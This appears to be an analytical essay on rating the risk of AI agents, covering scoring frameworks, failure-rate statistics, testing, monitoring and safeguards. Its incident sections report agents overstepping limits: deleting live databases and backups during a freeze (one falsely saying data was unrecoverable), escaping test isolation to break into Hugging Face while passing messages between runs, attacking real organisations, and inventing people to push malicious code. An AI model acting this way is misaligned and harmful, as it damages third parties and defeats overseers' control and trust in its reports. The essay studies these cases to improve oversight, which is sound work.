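Liu and colleagues define a transaction agent by its ability to execute financial or commercial actions, such as purchases and payments, so one would expect it to get a 3 for action authority under TrustX ARC. In their sample scores, however, they give it a 1, which is meant for agents that can only read or advise.

The difference changes the agent's risk tier, because a single 3 makes an agent high-risk. With a 1 for action authority, the agent's highest score is 2, its total is 15, and it is medium-risk. A 3 raises the total to 17 and makes the agent high-risk. A 2, the score for creating or modifying content, would also have left it at medium-risk.

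The sample scores illustrate typical agents, and the 1 may be a slip. It could also be a judgement that such agents usually have narrow authority, but Liu and colleagues write that these agents execute actions autonomously. Other scores are open to the same question. The agent gets a 1 for reversibility, meaning its actions are fully reversible, although a company may not be able to recover a payment to a fraudster. It also gets a 1 for system reach, meaning it uses one internal system, but payments often go through a bank or another outside company.

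Liu and colleagues identify subjective scoring as a primary limitation. They tried to reduce the subjectivity with detailed descriptions, and they ask users to suggest better definitions and examples. Their scoring of the transaction agent shows that the descriptions don't guarantee consistent scores, even when the people who wrote them do the scoring.

The rule that one 3 is enough also magnifies small disagreements. Suppose an agent should score 2 on all twelve dimensions, and an assessor has a 5% chance of giving a 3 instead on each. The chance of at least one 3 is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Two such assessors, working independently, would put the agent in the same tier only about half the time, although each gets 95% of the scores right on average. A second person should therefore check every score of 3, and every 2 that might be a 3, before the company settles the tier.

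### Teams that rate their own systems

Disagreements can go in either direction, but a team that wants to launch its agent has a reason to rate the risk too low. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that teams systematically underestimate the risks of their own AI systems. Optimism makes failure seem unlikely. An early guess of "low risk" becomes an anchor, so later evidence moves the rating less than it should. People also look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Finally, a high rating can delay the launch or require spending on safeguards.

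The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Murphy and Matthews cite general research on judgement, management and accidents, and present no data of their own on how AI teams rate risk. They also list expensive failures, including a house-pricing model that cost the property company Zillow $304 million. They write that such failures happened at organisations that followed standard assessment practices, but they don't report how those organisations had rated the risk, so a team may have rated it correctly and gone ahead anyway. A list of failures also leaves out systems that teams rated low-risk and which caused no trouble.

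Some evidence suggests that assessors also overrate risk. Aiken's participants were reluctant to say that any AI system performed a non-critical activity, and some of the employees in the web-tool test worried about hypothetical misuse. appliedAI assumed that companies in doubt would choose the high-risk class to be safe. This is not strong evidence about teams under pressure to launch, because Aiken's participants had nothing to gain from a low rating and appliedAI was making an assumption. Still, raising every self-assessment by one level to correct for optimism would be a mistake.

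Murphy and Matthews propose replacing broad judgements with 64 observable factors. To judge how likely a biased decision is, an assessor asks whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected people are, and how often bias has caused incidents before. As a rule of thumb, each factor that applies raises a rating by one level, starting from 1. A system with many users and data that is both very sensitive and very valuable has three factors, so its impact rating is at least 4.

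Someone else can check these answers, which is a clear advantage over a number a team chose by feel. If the team claims to have tested the hiring agent for bias, an auditor can ask for the results. Assessors must still judge what counts as "very sensitive", and the rating also depends on how many factors the list happens to contain for each risk.

It also remains in their suggested formula:

Risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness/5).

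Each input is a rating from 1 to 5. If likelihood and impact are both rated 4 and the controls are rated 3, the score is 6.4. If an optimistic team rates its controls 4, the score halves to 3.2, and a rating of 5 reduces it to zero. A team could thus report that its agent poses no risk by rating its own safeguards 5, although, as Kaplan and Garrick point out, safeguards never reduce a risk to zero. An outsider should therefore rate the controls, even if the team rates everything else.

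Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that their method still needs testing in real organisations. In a fairly simple test, a company could have some teams use the factors and others the usual scale, then compare how closely assessors in each group agreed and, later, which ratings matched the incidents that occurred.

### What a clean record can prove

Assessors can't learn how often the access agent makes a disastrous change by rating more carefully. The obvious source is the agent's record, and if it contains no failures, the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could still be.

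Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. For the access task, with 20 changes a month and a loss of $1 million per disaster, the bounds are as follows:

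| Clean changes | Time needed | Upper bound on the probability | Expected monthly loss at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 1 year | 1.25% | $250,000 |
| 1,200 | 5 years | 0.25% | $50,000 |
| 3,000 | 12.5 years | 0.1% | $20,000 |
| 30,000 | 125 years | 0.01% | $2,000 |

To show that the agent fails at most once in 10,000 changes, the company would need about 30,000 changes without a failure, which would take 125 years. The $250,000 in the first row is a loss that a year without a disaster doesn't rule out, not a forecast. A clean first year is therefore very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

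Even 125 years might not be enough to establish the bound. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 changes has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. To have an even chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 43,000 changes. If it did fail once, the company would need about 47,000 changes in total to establish the same bound. A record that looks clean may also be wrong, because an intruder who got in through a bad change may not have been noticed.

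Ordinary refund errors are much easier to measure. If a clerk checks all 2,000 refunds from one month and finds 20 wrong ones, the 95% range for the error rate is roughly 0.6% to 1.4%. At $150 an error, the expected loss is between about $1,800 and $4,200 a month. These checks don't help with the rare fault that could lose the full $1 million. If that fault affects a whole month's payments at once, a year provides only 12 observations.

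For the hiring task, the volume is adequate but the errors are hard to identify. The company has to know the right rankings to count the wrong ones, so it needs recruiters to rank a sample of applicants without seeing the agent's list. If two recruiters disagree about 10% of the applicants, they can't establish that the agent ranks only 2% of them wrongly. Their disagreement adds error to the estimated probability of a wrong ranking.

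Other companies' records could shorten the wait. If 100 companies used the same access agent in the same way, together they would make 30,000 changes in 15 months. But this would work only if they shared their failures honestly and their systems were similar enough for one company's clean record to count as evidence for another. Even detailed records may not be enough, since *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing logs alone can be insufficient to determine the risk of changing an agent's set-up.

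### Simulated tests

A company can run the agent on a copy of its systems, where a disaster would do no harm, instead of waiting for live changes. At one minute per change, 30,000 tests would take about three weeks, or less if several ran at once.

However, the result applies to live work only if the tests resemble that work. If engineers write 300 test cases and run each 100 times, they have 30,000 runs but only 300 different situations. A situation that nobody thought to include could still cause a disaster every time it arises.

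A company needs fewer tests if it knows which changes are dangerous. Suppose only one change in 100 affects the administrators' own access, and only those changes could cause a disaster. If those changes fail at most once in 100, the overall probability is at most one in 10,000. Showing this takes 300 clean tests of those changes instead of 30,000 tests overall. The saving depends on both assumptions. If one of the other changes could also let an intruder in, the calculation would leave out that risk.

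A safeguard can reduce the number of tests needed in a similar way. If the agent proposes a disastrous change at most once in 100, and an automatic check misses at most one in 100 of those, disasters occur at most once in 10,000 changes. The company could test the agent on 300 changes and the check on 300 disastrous ones. If disasters were more frequent than one in 10,000, there would be less than a 0.3% chance of seeing no failures in either set of tests, so passing both would let the company be more than 99% confident in the combined limit. However, the agent and the check might fail together, for example if the check uses the same AI model and misreads a rule in the same way.

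### Expert estimates

If tests are impractical, the company can ask its engineers for a probability, and each should give a range as well as a best guess. Suppose three engineers' best guesses are 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. The middle guess gives an expected loss of $2,000 a month. The average, 0.00037, gives $7,400, mostly because of the most pessimistic engineer's guess. Before choosing between these figures, the company should find out what that engineer knows. A single agreed number would have hidden the disagreement, and if the engineers had discussed the question before answering, whoever spoke first might have anchored the rest.

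Nobody can check an estimate of 0.0001 against experience, but the company can test how well its engineers estimate things that happen often. It can ask them for ranges that should each have a 90% chance of containing the true figure, for example for the number of changes someone will have to reverse next month. If an engineer's ranges contain the true figure only half the time, they are too narrow, and the company should widen that engineer's range for disasters too. Poor predictions of common faults are a clear warning that an engineer's estimates of very rare ones may be unreliable, though good predictions don't prove that the engineer can estimate rare faults.

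### When to stop quantifying

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It covers advanced AI models in general rather than single tasks, and its advice is expert opinion that the paper did not test. It recommends estimating likelihood and severity in numbers where modelling is possible. Where the uncertainty is too large for this, assessors should work systematically through scenarios. If scenarios fail too, they should base the tier on what the system can do.

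Of the three tasks, ordinary refund errors clearly suit numerical estimates. Caputo and colleagues also consider cybersecurity well suited to them, because organisations already report many attacks and smaller incidents are likely to come before large ones. But a single company with 20 access changes a month has few incidents to learn from, so it might use scenarios alongside a wide numerical range. In Caputo and colleagues' method, the full harmful scenario defines the top tier and partial versions define lower ones. For the access task, the top tier could be an intruder in the live systems, the next a locked-out repair team, and the lowest a few employees blocked for an afternoon.

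They consider damage to fundamental rights inherently hard to quantify. In the hiring task, the company would therefore have to describe any unfairness in words, even if it could count the wrong rankings.

Caputo and colleagues also recommend a safety buffer, so that measurement error doesn't put a borderline system in too low a tier. The buffer should be larger where measurement is worse and where the harm is more serious. For example, the company might treat the access agent as if it failed once in 1,000 changes instead of once in 10,000. The factor of ten is a judgement, but it is stated openly, and the company can reduce it as test results come in.

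Capability ratings, the last resort in this order of preference, also need care. An engineer can look up an agent's permissions but has to judge its autonomy, and Aiken's participants and officials agreed less often on autonomy than on impact. A company that can't estimate a probability should therefore rely more on the agent's permissions than on a single score for its autonomy.

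## Whether a rating holds once the agent is running

An assessor rates the access agent as it is on one day. Over the next year the company may replace the model, add tools or start more copies, and the agent may do work that nobody assigned to it. Any of these can make the rating wrong even if every assessor agreed on it at launch.

### Changes to the set-up

Suppose the company gives the hiring agent an email tool so it can invite the top applicants to interviews and reject the rest. The agent ranks applicants as before, but a recruiter no longer checks the ranking before rejections go out. Under the CBRA, autonomy might rise from 1 to 3 and permissions from 1 to 2, which would raise the score from 4 to 24. The agent would also have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two and would need supervision. Its class under the AI Act would stay the same, because its purpose hasn't changed.

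A task can become riskier even if nobody changes the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the purchasing agent uses, and can use it to change contracts and approve payments. An assessor who rated the tool by itself would still call it low-risk, because the danger comes from what it connects to.

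A new model can also change what an agent does with the same tools, as Anthropic's security team found with its incident agent. The old model's record then becomes weaker evidence of how the agent will perform. If the company replaces the access agent's model every six months, each model makes at most 120 changes, so even with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate never falls below about 2.5%.

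### Low-rated actions that combine

In the access task, one change might add an outside contractor to a group of testers. A week later, another might give that group access to the live systems. An engineer could reasonably approve either change, but together they give the contractor access to the live systems. The agent's 240 changes in a year form 28,680 pairs, so reviewing each change by itself leaves many combinations unexamined.

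Instead of examining every pair of changes, the company could use software to list everyone who can enter the live systems after each change and compare that list with the people who should be able to. This check rates the combined result of all the changes so far, so it would flag the contractor's access whichever change came first.

### Work outside the assigned scope

A refund agent that can't find an order might create one in the database so that the payment goes through. The refund would be under $500, but the agent's rating didn't cover editing orders. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar agent that turns off security updates to avoid restarts because it has to keep a system running as much as possible.

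A rating based on permissions copes with this better than one based on purpose, but only if the assessor's list of permissions is complete.

### Copies that fail together

Suppose a software company runs 50 copies of an agent, one for each customer. Each copy has a 1% chance per month of a failure that costs $20,000. The expected loss is 50 × 0.01 × $20,000, or $10,000 a month, whether or not the failures are linked, but the worst months are much more expensive if they are.

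| How the copies fail | Expected loss per month | Chance of losing $1 million | Average of the worst 1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10,000 | Practically zero | about $64,000 |
| Mostly independently, with a 0.1% chance that all fail at once | $10,000 | 0.1% | about $156,000 |
| Always together | $10,000 | 1% | $1,000,000 |

In the middle row, each copy also has a 0.9% chance of failing independently. The shared fault accounts for only a tenth of each copy's risk, but it more than doubles the tail loss.

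Copies of one agent are likely to fail together because they share a model and often the same tools and instructions. A trick that works on one will probably work on the others. A company that rates each copy separately will miss this. Under the CBRA, each of 50 copies gets the same score as a single agent would, unless the assessor rates all 50 as one system with a larger impact radius. Linked failures also weaken the evidence from testing, because the rule of three assumes independent runs. If a hidden fault would affect either all 300 test runs or none, 300 clean runs are little better evidence of its absence than one.

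### Deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze on all changes. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it.

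In *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, Lemkin's company, SaaStr, says the main cause was that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. This let the agent write to the live database while it was developing the app. Lemkin's team had assumed the two versions used separate databases. The team had also given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, which did not stop it.

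An assessor who believed the agent was working on a test copy would have rated the task low-risk. That rating would have been right for a test copy, but the safeguard it relied on didn't exist. Checking what the agent's credentials could reach, as the Cloud Security Alliance advises, would probably have revealed the problem.

Much the same thing happened nine months later at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it used an access token with far broader permissions than the token's purpose required. It deleted the live database and the backups, which were on the same storage volume. The newest remaining restore point was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental companies couldn't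 find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars.

The two cases also show that reversibility can be hard to rate. Lemkin could undo a deletion that the agent described as permanent, while PocketOS had backups that were useless when it needed them. A company should therefore try restoring some data before it rates a deletion as reversible.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack in isolated environments, without some of the safeguards in its products. In July 2026, agents under test got past the isolation and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their test problems. OpenAI (2026) dates the main intrusion to 11–13 July. The company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

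The incident involved three of the four kinds of failure. The agents left their assigned scope, and they combined weaknesses that OpenAI says may not look dangerous individually. They also didn't fail independently. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in separate runs left messages for each other and pooled their discoveries, so one agent's success helped the rest.

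The test itself made this behaviour more likely. Its 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may have been impossible. These 198 problems made up 22% of the test but 93% of the problems the agents discussed in their messages.

A low rating might have been defensible in early May, but by July there was evidence that OpenAI's isolation was weaker than the company assumed. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that it could continue. OpenAI found a serious compromise on 5 July, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

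OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have made a large difference. In its preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround the model in its products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI obtained these results itself, after it knew what to look for. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the warnings in May and June.

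### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

The breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company discloses that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the exercises.

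This is the clearest case of a reasonable rating with a missing safeguard. An exercise against fictional companies can't harm a real one if the network is sealed, but nobody had checked that it was. Anthropic calls the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). That is only partly convincing, because Opus 4.7, the oldest model involved, realised in all four of its runs that the target was real and continued each time. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, although Anthropic cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

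Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. That rate is a poor estimate of the risk in another exercise. Four of the six runs broke into the same organisation, because a fictional company in their exercise shared its name with a real website. Another run of that exercise might well have had the same result, but a run on a properly sealed network could not have reached the real organisation.

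### AISI's 10 runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a similar incident in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A volunteer maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

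AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safety classifiers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* confirms that the agents did not break out of the test environment. AISI knew about every missing safeguard, so the error was in the rating. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

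Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but a company can't use this as the chance that its own agent will misbehave, because the conditions were far from ordinary use. The agents had a difficult hacking task and no instruction to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules.

The percentage also depends on which models AISI tested. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, or 21% of the 43 runs in which AISI used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3% of its 35 runs. The remaining five models accounted for none, out of 44 runs combined. With a different mix of models, the overall figure could have been close to zero or above 20%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

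The 8.2% rate doesn't carry over to the refund task, where it would mean an absurd 164 attacks on outsiders in 2,000 refunds. But the result doesn't show that the true rate is negligible either, and AISI writes that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is in other settings. An assessor can use the result to add attacks on outsiders to the list of what can go wrong, but still has to estimate their probability some other way.

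### How each approach would have rated the tasks

The ratings below are reconstructions, based on what an assessor could have believed before each incident.

| Task | Expected loss | EU AI Act | CBRA | Single actions | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit: develop an app | Small, for a test copy | No listed use | Low, for a test copy | High for deleting data | Missing safeguard |
| OpenAI: hacking test | Small, if the isolation holds | No listed use | Low, if the isolation holds | Low for fetching software, high for entering outside systems | Weak safeguard, then an outdated rating |
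| Anthropic: hacking exercise | Small, on a sealed network | No listed use | Low, on a sealed network | Low while targets seem fictional | Missing safeguard |
| AISI: hacking exercise | Uncertain, with open internet access | No listed use | Medium or high | High for contacting outsiders | Wrong rating |

The AI Act's list would not have flagged any of these tasks, because none has a purpose that the Act treats as sensitive.

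The CBRA score depends on whether the assessor believes the agent's isolation will hold. If the network is sealed, a hacking agent might get 1 for criticality, 3 for autonomy, 1 for permissions and 1 for impact radius, which multiply to a score of 3. If the agent can reach and change outside systems, permissions and impact radius both rise to 3 and the score becomes 27. An estimate of expected loss would change just as sharply, because it depends mostly on the chance that the isolation fails.

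TrustX ARC would have put all four agents in its top tier if they worked without real-time oversight. That would have been a correct warning, but TrustX ARC also puts the refund agent in its top tier.

Rating single actions would have helped most at Replit, because deleting live data is an obvious point to stop and ask. It would have been less reliable in Anthropic's exercises, because if a reviewer also believed the targets were fictional, an attack would have looked like the assigned work.

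A company can reduce the problem by writing down the condition each rating depends on, such as "low, provided the agent can't reach the internet". Someone can then test the condition before launch, and later readers will know that the rating depends on it.

### Which tasks to start with

On 1 May 2026, before the three hacking incidents came to light, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced the guidance that contains the purchasing example (CISA, 2026). CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to begin with clearly defined ones. They also advise organisations to consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent.

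The agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy gradually. None of the three example tasks is an obvious place to start, because the hiring agent handles personal data, the refund agent pays out money without approval, and the access agent controls entry to critical systems. A company that followed the advice might first let an agent look up orders and draft refunds for a clerk to pay. If the drafts proved accurate, the company could let the agent pay small refunds itself, and withdraw that permission if errors rose.

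The advice is cautious, but it depends on the company being able to recognise a low-risk task. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which still requires the company to rely on the same uncertain estimates. Anthropic notes that a hacking exercise with only fictional targets can also seem low-risk.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent attempts

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter about privileges. They say an agent should have only the permissions its task requires, and never broad or unrestricted access. It should not be able to change its own permissions. Software should check the agent's authority at each request, because a permission that was valid at start-up may no longer be valid. For high-impact actions, the agent should get credentials only when it needs them, and a person should approve the action first.

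These limits don't depend on whether the agent follows instructions. Replit's agent once ignored a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, it can now read the live database but not change it. However, Replit also explains that when a user publishes an app, any tables or columns the agent deleted in the development version are deleted from the live version too, so the user should review those changes before publishing.

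A limit also has to cover all copies of an agent together. If the payment system limits each refund agent to $50,000 a day, ten copies could still pay out $500,000.

The Hugging Face breach is the main evidence against relying on any single limit, because the agents broke through one that OpenAI had thought adequate. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. For the access task, the company could block changes to administrators' own access in one system and keep an emergency account in another system that the agent can't reach.

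### When to rate a task again

Reassessing only once a year would have missed most of these problems. A company should also rate a task again after a near miss or any change to the model, tools, data or permissions, when other agents begin to rely on the agent, and when the number of copies of the agent grows substantially. OpenAI had at least three occasions to reassess its tests between late May and 5 July.

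Most changes to an agent affect only one or two factors, so a company that changes its agent every week can limit costs by re-rating only those. If the refund agent gets a new tool for looking up deliveries, the assessor can check whether the tool exposes more data or accepts text from outsiders, and leave the other ratings alone. But several small changes can add up, and OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise this way over days or weeks. It recommends using AI agents to test continuously whether security guarantees still hold. A company with less money could automatically repeat a few tests after every change, for example by having the agent attempt a $501 refund and confirming that the payment system refuses it.

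### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring limits the damage when a rating turns out to be wrong, and the sooner someone notices the problem, the smaller the loss. In the refund task, a shared fault affecting every payment could cost the company up to about $33,000 a day, or $1 million if nobody noticed for a month.

Detection took longer than a day in the hacking tests. AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, and AISI detected them on 28 July and stopped the runs within an hour. At OpenAI, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alert that led to its investigation came 11 days later. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic learned of it on 24 July. AISI and Anthropic both concluded that they should have watched the tests as they ran, and AISI is now building monitoring that can block actions as well as report them.

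An alert also has to reach someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it, which didn't happen at OpenAI in June. A company can't assume that its staff will stay attentive either, since Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically. Software could instead suspend the agent's permissions after certain events, such as an attempt to reach a forbidden system, until a person investigates.

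Monitoring helps little when harm is both fast and permanent. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database and its backups with a single command, so an alert a minute later would not have saved either. The access agent could lock out the repair staff just as quickly, so the company needs to block that change in advance.
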